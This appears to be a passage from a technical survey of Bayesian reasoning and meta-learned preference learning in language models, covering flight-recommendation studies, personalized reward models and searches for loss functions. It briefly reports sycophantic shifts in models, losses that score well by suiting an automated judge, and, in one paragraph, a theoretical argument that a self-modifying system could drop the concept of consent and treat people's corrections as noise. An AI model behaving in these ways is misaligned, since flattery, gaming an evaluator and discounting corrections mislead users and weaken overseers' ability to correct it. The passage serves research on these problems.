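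Several models showed sycophantic shifts on tasks such as judging whether an action is moral or predicting how a conversation will end. The shifts increased the error in most models that already updated too much, but could reduce it in models that updated too little. Comparing the user with a third party suits questions on which the user has no special knowledge, but it would be misleading for questions about what the user wants, where the user's own statement should count for more than a stranger's.

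### The flight recommendation task

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an assistant recommend flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each round, the researchers also tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without giving it feedback on them.

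Each user is defined by a list of four weights, $\theta$, one for each feature of a flight. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and a negative weight means the user prefers low values of that feature. Excluding the user who is indifferent to everything, there are $5^4-1=624$ users. A user always picks the flight $o$ with the highest $\theta\cdot\phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ lists the flight's four features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

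With only 624 possible users, Qiu and colleagues could apply Bayes' rule exactly. Their Bayesian assistant starts by giving each user equal probability and, after each choice, rules out those who would have chosen differently. Suppose the user chooses a flight with price 0.1 and duration 0.8 over one with price 0.9 and duration 0.2, and the flights are otherwise identical. Someone with a weight of −1 on both features would have made the same choice, because the saving of 0.8 outweighs the extra 0.6 in duration. Someone with −0.5 on price and −1 on duration would have chosen the faster flight, so the assistant rules them out. It then recommends flights using the average weights of the remaining users. Its accuracy on new flights was 58% after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing.

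Most of the language models barely improved after the first round. Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters stayed at 37%, and GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. The clearest exception was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which rose from 45% to 58%. People who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users improved from 39% to 47%.

Qiu and colleagues found that the nine-billion-parameter Gemma did no better when they asked it to reason step by step, gave it the features as numbers, or extended the conversation to 30 rounds. Part of its problem was applying the user's preferences. Even when the prompt included the Bayesian assistant's estimate of those preferences, Gemma's recommendations were right only 38% of the time. When the researchers instead asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences and calculated the best flight from its ratings, accuracy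 was 48%, so Gemma had inferred a little more about the user than its recommendations showed.

### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

The researchers then tuned three models of seven to nine billion parameters on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the models learned to repeat the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and in the other they learned to recommend the flight the user preferred. Both versions are a form of meta-training, with each user as a task, because the tuned model adapts to a new conversation through its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

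They tested the tuned models on flights and on two tasks not included in the tuning. The hotel task has the same structure but describes each hotel by its distance to the centre, price, rating and amenities. The shopping task uses descriptions of real products, and each user has goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds.

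| Task and model | Untuned | Tuned on correct answers | Tuned on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights, Llama 3 | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels, Llama 3 | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Shopping, Gemma 2 | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Shopping, Llama 3 | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Shopping, Qwen 2.5 | 43 | 66 | 69 |

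An exact Bayesian assistant would also get 81% on hotels. For shopping, where nobody could list all the possible users, the same models tuned directly on shopping conversations reached 81–84%. The tuning on flights therefore transferred well, even to a task with much less tidy preferences. Two of the differences on shopping are not statistically significant: between untuned Llama and the Llama tuned on correct answers, and between Qwen's two tuned versions.

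The Bayesian assistant's mistakes can be better training examples than the correct answers because its guesses follow from choices that the model has also seen. After one or two choices, many kinds of user are still possible, and they would choose differently from the next three flights, so the correct answer depends on something the model can't know. Random mistakes don't help in the same way, and Gemma reached only 45% when Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones.

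In theory, tuning on correct answers should also lead towards Bayesian forecasts, by the same derivation as for other meta-trained predictors. It may have fallen so far short because the training examples were noisy and too few, although Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement from adding more examples.

The flight test used new flights but the same 624 kinds of user as the tuning. It therefore measures how well the models learned to tell these users apart, not how they would treat other kinds of user.

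### People with common and uncommon tastes

Qiu and colleagues next recruited 500 people as users. Each person rated their preferences for the four features and then chose from five sets of three flights. The untuned models now did well from the start, before seeing any choices, but still did not improve over the rounds. The tuned models did improve, and those that learned from the Bayesian assistant consistently did better than those that learned from correct answers.

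The good start was probably due to the participants' predictable tastes. Most of them preferred cheaper flights, for instance, while the simulated users were as likely to prefer expensive ones. Untuned Gemma was right about 60% of the time for simulated users with tastes that the participants had stated, compared with 37% for all 624 simulated users. Its prior evidently suits common tastes, but the prior itself is less clear. When asked about a user it had no information about, Gemini 1.5 Pro described someone who prefers cheap, short and early flights. Gemma mostly answered that the user had no preference, except for fewer stops, but its answers may not reflect the prior it uses to make recommendations.

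The same prior makes recommendations worse for people with uncommon tastes. Untuned Gemma's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between a user's weights and the model's stated prior, on a scale that goes up to about 2. Accuracy did not fall this way for the exact assistant or the Gemma that had learned from it. Someone who likes long flights would get poor recommendations from the untuned model, and repeatedly choosing long flights would not correct them.

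A strong prior would not cause this by itself. The bound from Ortega and colleagues implies that a Bayesian learner that gave an uncommon taste a prior probability of 1% would lose at most about 6.6 bits in total before it adapted. The untuned model's loss continues for as long as the person uses it. In one test, the researchers used participants' stated preferences to work out which flight each person should prefer in each of 100 new sets. Untuned Gemma was the most accurate at first and became less accurate as it saw more of the person's choices.

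Average accuracy can hide a model's poor performance for users with uncommon tastes. If nine users in ten have common tastes, and the model is right 60% of the time for them and 35% for everyone else, its average accuracy is 57.5%. A developer who looked only at that average would probably miss the lower accuracy for the minority.

### Beliefs inside the tuned models

A model could imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations without keeping track of what the user probably wants. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models from Qiu and colleagues' experiment, mainly the three versions of Gemma. They also measured how often each version agreed with the assistant, whether or not the assistant was right about the user. The version tuned on the assistant's recommendations agreed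 84% of the time, the version tuned on correct answers 69%, and the untuned version close to chance. When the assistant-tuned version disagreed, it usually leaned towards the assistant's second choice rather than its last.

The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple functions that estimate a quantity from a network's activations. From about layer 15 of 42, the probes could recover an estimate of the user's tastes from both tuned models. The estimates from the model taught by the Bayesian assistant were closer to that assistant's own. The same probes recovered very little from the untuned model.

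To test whether the model uses the beliefs found in its activations, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced part of the activations with a pattern typical of, for example, users who strongly prefer cheap flights. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the Bayesian assistant's would have, and stayed the same when it would not have. A model that ignored the new belief would score about 0.5 on their measure. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77 and the other tuned model 0.52. Changing a single place had no effect, and they had to change eight layers and 33 positions in the text, so the belief seems to be spread widely through the network.

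They also used the exact formula to calculate recommendations from each model's decoded beliefs. For the Bayesian-taught model, this raised agreement with the assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using its beliefs almost as well as possible. For the model tuned on correct answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which shows that it had learned more about the user than it used in its recommendations, much like the models in the film-rating test. However, linear probes may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, so the remaining errors may not all come from poor beliefs.

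### Assumptions that came with the teaching

The Bayesian assistant's assumptions about users also affected what the models learned, most clearly in the case of its prior. Gemma learned to adapt from assistants with three different priors, but not equally well. It reached 76% when the assistant considered all users equally likely, as they were in the test. It reached 71% when the assistant started from Gemma's own stated prior, and 66% when the assistant started from the opposite prior.

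The list of features and the way they combine are also fixed. Each feature contributes linearly to a flight's score, so a user who cares only about departure time must want either the earliest flight or the latest. The prior gives no probability to a traveller who prefers to leave at midday, and the Bayesian assistant can only conclude from that traveller's choices that they prefer early flights, prefer late flights or don't care. The transfer to shopping shows that the tuned models can handle other features, but the users there also had fixed goals defined by the researchers.

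The teaching also assumed that preferences stay the same, and the prompt stated this. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that changing the order of the earlier rounds did not significantly affect the tuned models' agreement with the assistant. They treat this as a strength, which is right if preferences are stable. But if someone changed jobs after the third booking and no longer pays for their own flights, their last two choices should count for more. The models in the coin experiment that gave less weight to older evidence might adapt to such a change faster. Both flight studies kept preferences constant, so they do not show how the tuned models would respond to a change.

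Finally, the exact assistant updates as if people always choose what they prefer, so a single careless choice can permanently rule out the user's true preferences. When Tsvilodub and colleagues made one of a simulated user's choices random, the assistant's accuracy fell from 81% to 68%, and with three random choices, to 42%. The tuned Gemma inherited this assumption only in part. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, it was more accurate than the exact assistant when between 10% and 60% of choices were random, and the tuned models also did better than the exact assistant with the human participants. A network that only approximates the assistant probably never gives any preference a probability of exactly zero, so it could recover from a careless choice.

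The participants' choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent behaviour, which surely explains some of the mismatch. But the questionnaire asked people to place themselves on a scale from early to late departures, so they could not express a preference for midday. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the assumed form of the preferences.

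### Newer models and explicit updates

The models in these experiments are old and mostly small by current standards. Those that Qiu and colleagues tuned date from 2024, and it is unclear whether larger models or models that reason at length before answering would benefit from tuning in the same way. The 70-billion-parameter Llama improved without any tuning, which suggests that the weakness may shrink with size.

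Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt contained labelled cases with up to five yes-or-no features, where the probability of a positive outcome depended only on how many features were present. The models reported the probability for a new case and, in a separate prompt, chose an action under stated costs. The researchers divided the total loss into two parts:

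$$R_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{L(a_{\hat p},p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{wrong probability}}+\underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a_{\hat p},p^*)}_{\text{action at odds with it}}$$

$L(a,p^*)$ is the expected cost of action $a$ under the true probability $p^*$. $a^*$ is the best action, $\hat a$ is the action the model chose, and $a_{\hat p}$ is the action that would be best if the model's reported probability were correct.

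With no features or one, the three models and Gemini 3 Flash made no errors when they reasoned before answering. With three and five features, errors appeared, mostly in the reported probabilities. Some of these errors apparently arose because the models expected it to matter which features were present, and not just how many. When Sun and colleagues scored the same answers under that assumption, the errors were smaller. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made large errors even on the simplest problems. Even when the prompt gave it the correct probability, its action was consistent with that probability only 87–90% of the time.

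Models that reason thus seem to largely avoid the basic failures in the coin experiments. But the right answer in this test was always a frequency in the prompt, and none of the problems involved working out what a person wants. The results do not show whether a few unusual choices would override such a model's prior about a typical user.

One workaround is to use the language model only for the prior and compute the update with Bayes' rule. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, ask a model for quantities such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. They convert the answers into the centre of a bell-curve prior over preference weights, then update it on the person's choices. On seven datasets of people's choices about transport, cars, beer and credit cards, this method was up to 18 percentage points more accurate than giving the past choices to the language model directly,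 and never significantly worse. Before any choices were observed, the prior was 5 to 40 points more accurate than a prior with no information.

Arcanjo and colleagues had to set the width of the prior themselves because the plausible ranges the language model gave for each quantity were too narrow. The ranges needed widening about 16-fold before the learner could adapt properly to what people chose. On most datasets, a prior based only on a description of the task worked almost as well as one based on facts about the individual, so most of the model's useful knowledge was about what a typical person would want.

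## What do preference learners inherit from the people and tasks they were trained on?

In the flight recommendation study, language models learned to infer tastes from simulated users. The same approach works with other kinds of feedback, and for robots as well as language models. Each person, or each goal a person might have, counts as one task. The value learner sees a few of that person's choices or demonstrations and infers a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them.

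Most of these systems learn from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt, or two clips of a robot, and picks the better one. The usual human model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the person's reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in reward into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1.39 gives the better response an 80% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Under this model, people make mistakes, but they make fewer when the rewards are further apart.

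During meta-training, the learner receives a set $D_u$ of comparisons from user $u$ and has to predict another comparison by the same user, in which $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other one:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p(u)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y^+\succ y^-\mid x,D_u)\big]$$

This is the expected-loss objective from earlier, with people as the tasks and $p(u)$ as the task distribution. By the same derivation, the best possible learner weights each kind of person by how common that kind was in training and how well their preferences explain the comparisons so far.

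### An uncommon preference

Suppose 5% of the training users prefer short answers, the rest prefer long ones, and each comparison matches the user's real preference 80% of the time. Out of 10,000 users, 500 prefer short answers, and about 256 of them will choose the short answer three times in a row. About 76 of the other 9,500 will do so by mistake. After three short choices, the odds that the user really prefers short answers are 256 to 76. After only two, the odds are 320 to 380, so the learner still predicts that the user prefers long answers.

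Each consistent comparison multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each contrary one divides them by 4. A real user makes mistakes, so reaching the required lead takes more comparisons on average than it would if every comparison were consistent.

| Share of training users with the preference | Starting odds | Consistent comparisons needed | Average number with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 3 (64 to 19) | 5 |
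| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 5 (1,024 to 999) | 8.3 |
| 0 | 0 | no number suffices | – |

The delay is correct given the training population, in which two choices of the short answer come more often from someone who prefers long answers and slipped twice than from someone who prefers short ones. A single reward model for everyone would serve the minority even worse, because it would never adapt to them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such a model averages over conflicting preferences and so favours the majority.

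But the delay depends on the people in the training data, who may differ from the people who use the system. If 30% of actual users prefer short answers but only 0.1% of training users did, that 30% must provide enough evidence to overcome prior odds of 999 to 1 against their preference. An exact Bayesian learner cannot learn a preference that no training user had. A trained network might still learn one, as transformers did with new weight lists in the regression experiments, but the training objective does not reward it for doing so.

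### From goals to people

Early work of this kind treated each goal as a task. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a reward function from demonstrations, which is difficult because many reward functions fit a few demonstrations equally well. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner et al., 2019) narrowed the possibilities by using MAML to learn starting weights for a reward network. In its model of human behavior, demonstrators choose each path with probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the path's total reward, so they usually choose good paths but not always the best.

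In one test, each task was a small map with a goal object and two obstacles, all drawn from a set of 100 objects. The demonstrator preferred dirt to grass. The meta-trained learner could infer the reward from a few demonstrations and apply it after the objects had moved. Learning from scratch needed at least 20 demonstrations to match it. In simulated houses, where an agent had to fetch an object and carry it elsewhere, the meta-trained learner succeeded on 52.3% of new tasks after five demonstrations, compared with 42.4% for learning from scratch.

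Starting weights chosen to fit the training tasks on average did worse (37.3%) than random starting weights. The advantage therefore came from training the network to adapt, not just from having seen related tasks. Xu and colleagues assumed new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, although their learner also worked on objects it had never seen.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used comparisons instead of demonstrations. They meta-trained a reward model on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and tested it on six others. The robots learned nearly all of the new tasks with a twentieth of the comparisons used by PEBBLE, an earlier method without meta-training. PEBBLE could need tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than anyone would answer, so this reduction made it practical to use real people. But the two options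 in the comparisons that should have been most informative often looked identical to people, so the researchers had to let them skip some.

A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made good progress this way with feedback from a person. The meta-trained reward model instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, probably because handling objects had been useful in the training tasks. Hejna and Sadigh call this over-regularization, and they expect learning from scratch to do better on tasks very different from those in meta-training.

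Both methods use a fixed human model. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained an observer network to predict what agents in a grid world would do next from a little of their past behaviour. The network's weights hold what the training agents have in common, which serves as the prior, and a short numerical summary of one agent's behaviour serves as the posterior for that agent. With simple random agents, the observer's predictions came close to those of an exact Bayesian calculation.

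When the observer watched trained agents that saw only part of their surroundings, it implicitly learned that agents can have false beliefs. Nobody had programmed this in, so an observer can learn a better model of humans than its designers would have given it. But its training rewards only correct predictions of behaviour, so if every agent in the population had the same bad habit, the observer could predict that habit perfectly without treating it as a mistake.

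### Synthetic people

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) applied the set-up to open-ended questions. Their three-billion-parameter language model reads a few comparisons from one user and then a new question, and learns to favour the response this user would prefer. Collecting enough comparisons from real people would have been expensive, so they used language models to generate more than a million. For general questions, they created 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age group, region and gender, and had GPT-4o choose the response each persona would prefer.

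Several decisions about these personas became part of the prior. Early personas were vague, so the same one might prefer vegan cake recipes in one comparison and steakhouses in another. In such cases GPT-4o picked a preference at random and added a matching detail to the persona. This lowered the average uncertainty of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (a coin flip has 0.69), which is roughly equivalent to going from giving the same answer 66% of the time to giving it 97% of the time.

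The choices of the flight study's participants suggest that real people are less consistent. A learner that expects 97% consistency multiplies the odds of a preference by about 32 after each choice that supports it, so one careless click would be enough to make it favour a preference that 5% of the training users held.

Singh and colleagues also generated new data when the personas disagreed with one another too much, because meta-learning only works if users have enough in common for what is learned about one to help with the next. Doing so also makes people with very unusual tastes rarer in training. The prior matters a great deal here, because $N$ yes-or-no choices can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user. Telling 1,500 personas apart would take at least 11 comparisons, even with no mistakes.

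An automated judge compared each method's responses for synthetic users with those of the untuned model:

| Method | Win rate over the untuned model |
|---|---|
| User's comparisons in the prompt, no tuning | 63.2% |
| Ordinary preference tuning, same for all users | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, describing the user before it answers | 90.3% |
| Untuned model given the true persona | 90.9% |

The researchers then recruited 50 people, asked them for some comparisons, and showed them pairs of responses to 11 further questions. Although FSPO was trained on synthetic people, the participants preferred its response to the untuned model's 68.2% of the time, and to that of a model fine-tuned on the same variety of viewpoints 72.3% of the time.

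It is unclear how much of this came from personalization. Ordinary preference tuning had beaten the untuned model 72.4% of the time with synthetic users, but the human study did not include it. The participants were balanced by gender and continent to match the personas, so the study provides little evidence about populations the personas did not cover. Apart from a test on PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings that includes controversial topics, Singh and colleagues left out questions about values because of the risk of amplifying biases.

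### People who are hard to fit

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, trained on comparisons from real people. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, describes each user $i$ by a few weights on base reward functions $\phi_k$ that all users share:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The method adapts only these weights to a new user, as MAML would, while the outer loop also adjusts the base functions. Adapting so few numbers makes overfitting less likely but limits which tastes the model can represent.

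The experiments used only two base functions. Multiplying both of a user's weights by the same positive number doesn't change which response ranks higher, so a user's rankings depend only on the direction of their two-weight vector. Adding more functions brought no noticeable gain. People's tastes might be that simple, or a few comparisons per person may be too few to reveal anything more complicated.

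An average over users gives small groups little influence on the outer loop. Cai and colleagues therefore give more weight to users whom the model still predicts badly after adapting:

$$\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i-\tau}{\gamma}\right)L_i$$

$L_i$ is the loss on user $i$'s held-out comparisons, and the threshold $\tau$ is set so that half of the users in a batch have losses above it. With the paper's setting of $\gamma=0.5$, a user whose loss is 1 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.88, and one whose loss is 1 below gets 0.12. Hard-to-fit people therefore influence meta-training as if they were more common than they are. This could help people with unusual tastes, but someone who clicks at random also has a high loss and gets the same extra weight.

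The method was tested on 1,287 people from PRISM and 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Half of each group was left out of meta-training. For these new users, the method predicted 65.2% of choices correctly on PRISM, while a single reward model for everyone predicted 64.2%. On the summaries, the figures were 69.6% and 67.8%. Most other personalized methods hardly beat the single model, and some did worse on PRISM.

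For the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, accuracy was only 37.9%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. This is partly because the group was selected for low accuracy. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and 12 test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 40% by chance. Comparing versions of the method is more informative. Accuracy in the worst tenth was 37.2% without the extra weight for hard-to-fit users and 36.1% without meta-learning. Reweighting therefore helped very little, and concentrating on the hardest 10% in each batch instead of the hardest half made the results worse even for the people it was meant to help.

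A closer personal fit may also reinforce a user's existing biases, as Singh and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both warn. Cai and colleagues add that when a reward function is learned from a few comparisons, a model can more easily raise its score without giving the person what they want.

### What later work changed

The later methods differ mainly in how they adapt to a new person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also uses shared base functions, but a network infers a new user's weights in one pass, without gradient steps. The network first estimates a probability distribution for the user, so the method can account for uncertainty about them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* reports that reward models make poor use of comparisons in their prompts. Its method instead stores each user's history in a small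 set of weights that changes as the model reads that history.

Larger models alone do not seem to solve the problem. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. The 7-billion-parameter version of one reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version in all three domains.

Theoretical work has found limits on what a learner can infer from people's comparisons. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) finds that the diversity of the training users determines whether a learner can identify their shared reward directions from their comparisons. For example, if all the training users liked jokes equally, their comparisons would give a learner little basis for representing humour separately from friendliness. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a learner given only yes-or-no choices cannot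 adapt correctly to unfamiliar human reward models, even with unlimited data. Also recording how long people take to choose removes this limit in theory, and it made the learner more robust in experiments with human decisions.

### Searching for a loss

In all of these systems, people chose the loss function that turns comparisons into weight changes. Researchers have also searched for that function automatically. The usual starting point is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model $\pi$ on comparisons without a separate reward model. It depends on how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response, relative to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

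$$\rho=g(y^+)-g(y^-),\qquad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $g(y)$ is positive if the model gives response $y$ a higher probability than the reference model does.

DPO minimises $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$, which follows from the Bradley–Terry model. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference. Other functions of $\beta\rho$ give other algorithms, each with a different assumption about what a comparison means.

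Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write such loss functions as code. They used each candidate to train a seven-billion-parameter model on the same comparisons. GPT-4 then graded the trained model's answers to MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and the grade went into the prompt for the next proposal. The search covered about 100 losses. It maximised GPT-4's grades for one model's answers to one set of questions, so a loss could score well by suiting GPT-4's grading, that model or those questions.

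| Loss | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2% |
| DBAQL, best in the search | 7.978 | 10.7% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% |

The loss with the highest score in the search did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, another benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge. Its 0.09-point lead over DPO on MT-Bench may have been luck, since two models trained with DPO, one by Lu and colleagues and one from an official release, differed by 0.08. The researchers chose DiscoPOP partly because it did well on AlpacaEval and other new tasks, so its results on those tasks are not a fully independent test.

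A judge's biases can also determine which loss a search selects. In Reddit summarization, the judge preferred summaries from models trained with PADLL, a discovered loss, to human-written ones 88.5% of the time, compared with 88.3% for DPO. Correcting for the judge's length bias changed these figures to 76.1% for PADLL and 82.8% for DPO. A search that used the corrected score would therefore have kept DPO instead of PADLL.

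DiscoPOP's formula has a feature that a person would be unlikely to include on purpose:

$$f(\beta\rho)=\big(1-s\big)\log\big(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\big)+s\,e^{-\beta\rho},\qquad s=\sigma(\beta\rho/0.05)$$

With $\beta=0.05$, the value used throughout the search, the loss is 0.85 at the start of training, where $\rho=0$. It rises to 0.88 at $\rho=1$ and falls to 0.81 at $\rho=-1$. For a single comparison, the first gradient step therefore moves the model towards the response that the person rejected. The loss falls again once $\rho$ is large enough, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this initial rise might even help training.

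It can fail under conditions that differ from those of the search. In a test where the model had to write positive film reviews, a run with $\beta=0.01$ got stuck writing mostly negative ones. The researchers suspect that the run was trapped in the dip on the wrong side of zero. Training collapsed when $\beta$ was 2.5 or above.

### Losses that expect bad labels

A search can do without the judge if someone knows the true reward. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated four-legged robot that could already walk and had to learn to walk without one leg. Each preference dataset had 1,280 pairs of runs, labelled according to the true reward. The researchers flipped a share of the labels in some datasets and mixed good and bad runs at random in others. An evolutionary search adjusted small networks that defined the loss, scoring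 each candidate by the true reward earned by the robot it trained.

| Loss | Clean data | Mixed quality | 10% of labels flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| SimPO, a hand-written alternative | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |
| Found on mixed-quality data, restricted form | 3,206 | 3,153 | 1,319 | −3,967 |
| Found on mixed-quality data, flexible form | 3,560 | 3,627 | 3,371 | 2,681 |
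| Found with 30% of labels flipped | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

A robot trained directly on the true reward scored about 3,900. The restricted loss was found on mixed-quality data with no false labels, and it failed badly when 30% of the labels were false. The loss found on the noisiest data did well on every dataset.

That loss had acquired a bias against labels that contradict what the robot currently does. Hand-written losses usually make their largest updates on such labels, but the discovered loss still imitated the preferred run while hardly using the comparison with the rejected one. This makes sense when nearly a third of the labels are false, since a surprising label is then quite likely to be a mistake. But if the same loss were used to train on people's labels, it would also discount surprising labels that were sincere, and people with uncommon preferences would produce many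 of those.

The flexible losses also did poorly when Alfano and colleagues used them to train language models. The researchers suspect overfitting to the robot task, where the data covered the possible situations much better than text data can. The search had also tested the losses only on a narrow range of log-probabilities, and their shape was irregular outside that range. A loss the researchers designed by hand, using what they learned from the search, had the highest win rate in all three language-model tests, and in two of the three after a correction for length.

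*AutoPref* (2026) has since used a language model to guide a search for loss functions in neural combinatorial optimization, where networks learn to solve problems such as planning delivery routes. Each candidate loss needs its own training run, so the search saves computation by judging candidates on short runs. Like learned optimizers scored on short runs, a loss selected this way might suit the beginning of training better than the end.

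## Does more human feedback remove the inherited assumptions?

Enough data will often overwhelm an inherited prior, as three hundred specimens would have done in the insect example, but this depends on three conditions. The prior must not rule out the truth, the data must distinguish the truth from the other hypotheses, and the learner must be right about how the data depend on the truth. Feedback about what people want can violate any of these conditions.

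### When data overwhelm a prior

The classical result is Doob's theorem, which Joseph Doob proved in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is a random draw from the learner's prior, that each observation is an independent draw from the distribution this hypothesis implies, and that no two hypotheses imply the same distribution. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates around the truth as the number of observations grows.

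That probability comes from the learner's own prior. Miller discusses the objection that the theorem holds even for a prior with all its weight on one hypothesis, although the posterior is then wrong whenever that hypothesis is wrong. So the theorem gives no guarantee for kinds of people to whom meta-training gave no probability. In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz found conditions that guarantee the posterior will converge on a particular truth. According to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), the prior must give positive probability to hypotheses close to that truth, as measured by KL divergence, and the data must be able to rule out more distant ones. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) remarks that Doob's result may be enough for a Bayesian but not for a frequentist. A developer whose system will serve actual people, rather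 than random draws from its prior, needs the stronger guarantee.

If the support leaves out the truth, the learner can never reach it, just as the flight assistant can never learn that the traveller prefers to leave at midday. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a system that modifies itself could create such gaps later. If it discarded the concept of consent because it did not help earn reward, it would treat people's corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. This argument is theoretical and is not based on observations of deployed systems.

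If two hypotheses predict the same data, the posterior odds between them stay at the prior odds forever.

The third failure is harder to notice because the learner becomes confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a person prefers option A but picks B 60% of the time because the website lists B first. The learner assumes that people pick what they prefer 80% of the time, regardless of order. Each choice then shifts the odds by a factor of 4, so 60 choices of B and 40 of A shift them by a factor of $4^{20}$, about a trillion, towards B. This happens even though "wants A" was in the support and the data distinguished the two hypotheses.

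Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general result of this kind. Under technical conditions, if the true distribution of the data lies outside the prior's support, the posterior concentrates near the distribution in the support that has the smallest KL divergence from it. In the example, the divergence is 0.10 nats for "wants B" and 0.38 for "wants A", so "wants B" fits the person's clicks better, though neither fits exactly. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which positive prior probability near the closest distribution is not enough for the posterior to concentrate there. Two distributions can also tie for closest. The two-coin learner never settled because a fair coin is equally far from both of its coins.

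Being closest in this sense means predicting the data best, which doesn't guarantee being right about the quantity of interest. Kleijn and van der Vaart also show that a learner that wrongly assumes bell-shaped errors can still estimate a regression curve correctly, because the best-predicting curve is still the true one.

### A causal prior that outlasts its data

Researchers have found this kind of persistence in prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers that learn a chosen prior from artificial datasets. Several recent ones estimate treatment effects from records of who received which treatment. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), these networks differ mainly in the causal structures their priors assume.

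The difficulty with such records is confounding. Suppose a drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, but doctors give it almost exclusively to severe cases. About 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 60% of untreated patients, so the drug appears harmful. The degree of observed confounding is the true average effect minus the difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated patients. Here it is 10 − (−10) = 20 percentage points.

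In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) generated 512 datasets of 10,000 cases each from the priors of three such networks and found that the confounding was concentrated around zero. Nobody had chosen that assumption directly. It arises because a program that draws the rules for who gets treated and who recovers separately seldom makes both depend on the same patient characteristics. A network with this prior tends to attribute a difference between treated and untreated patients to the treatment.

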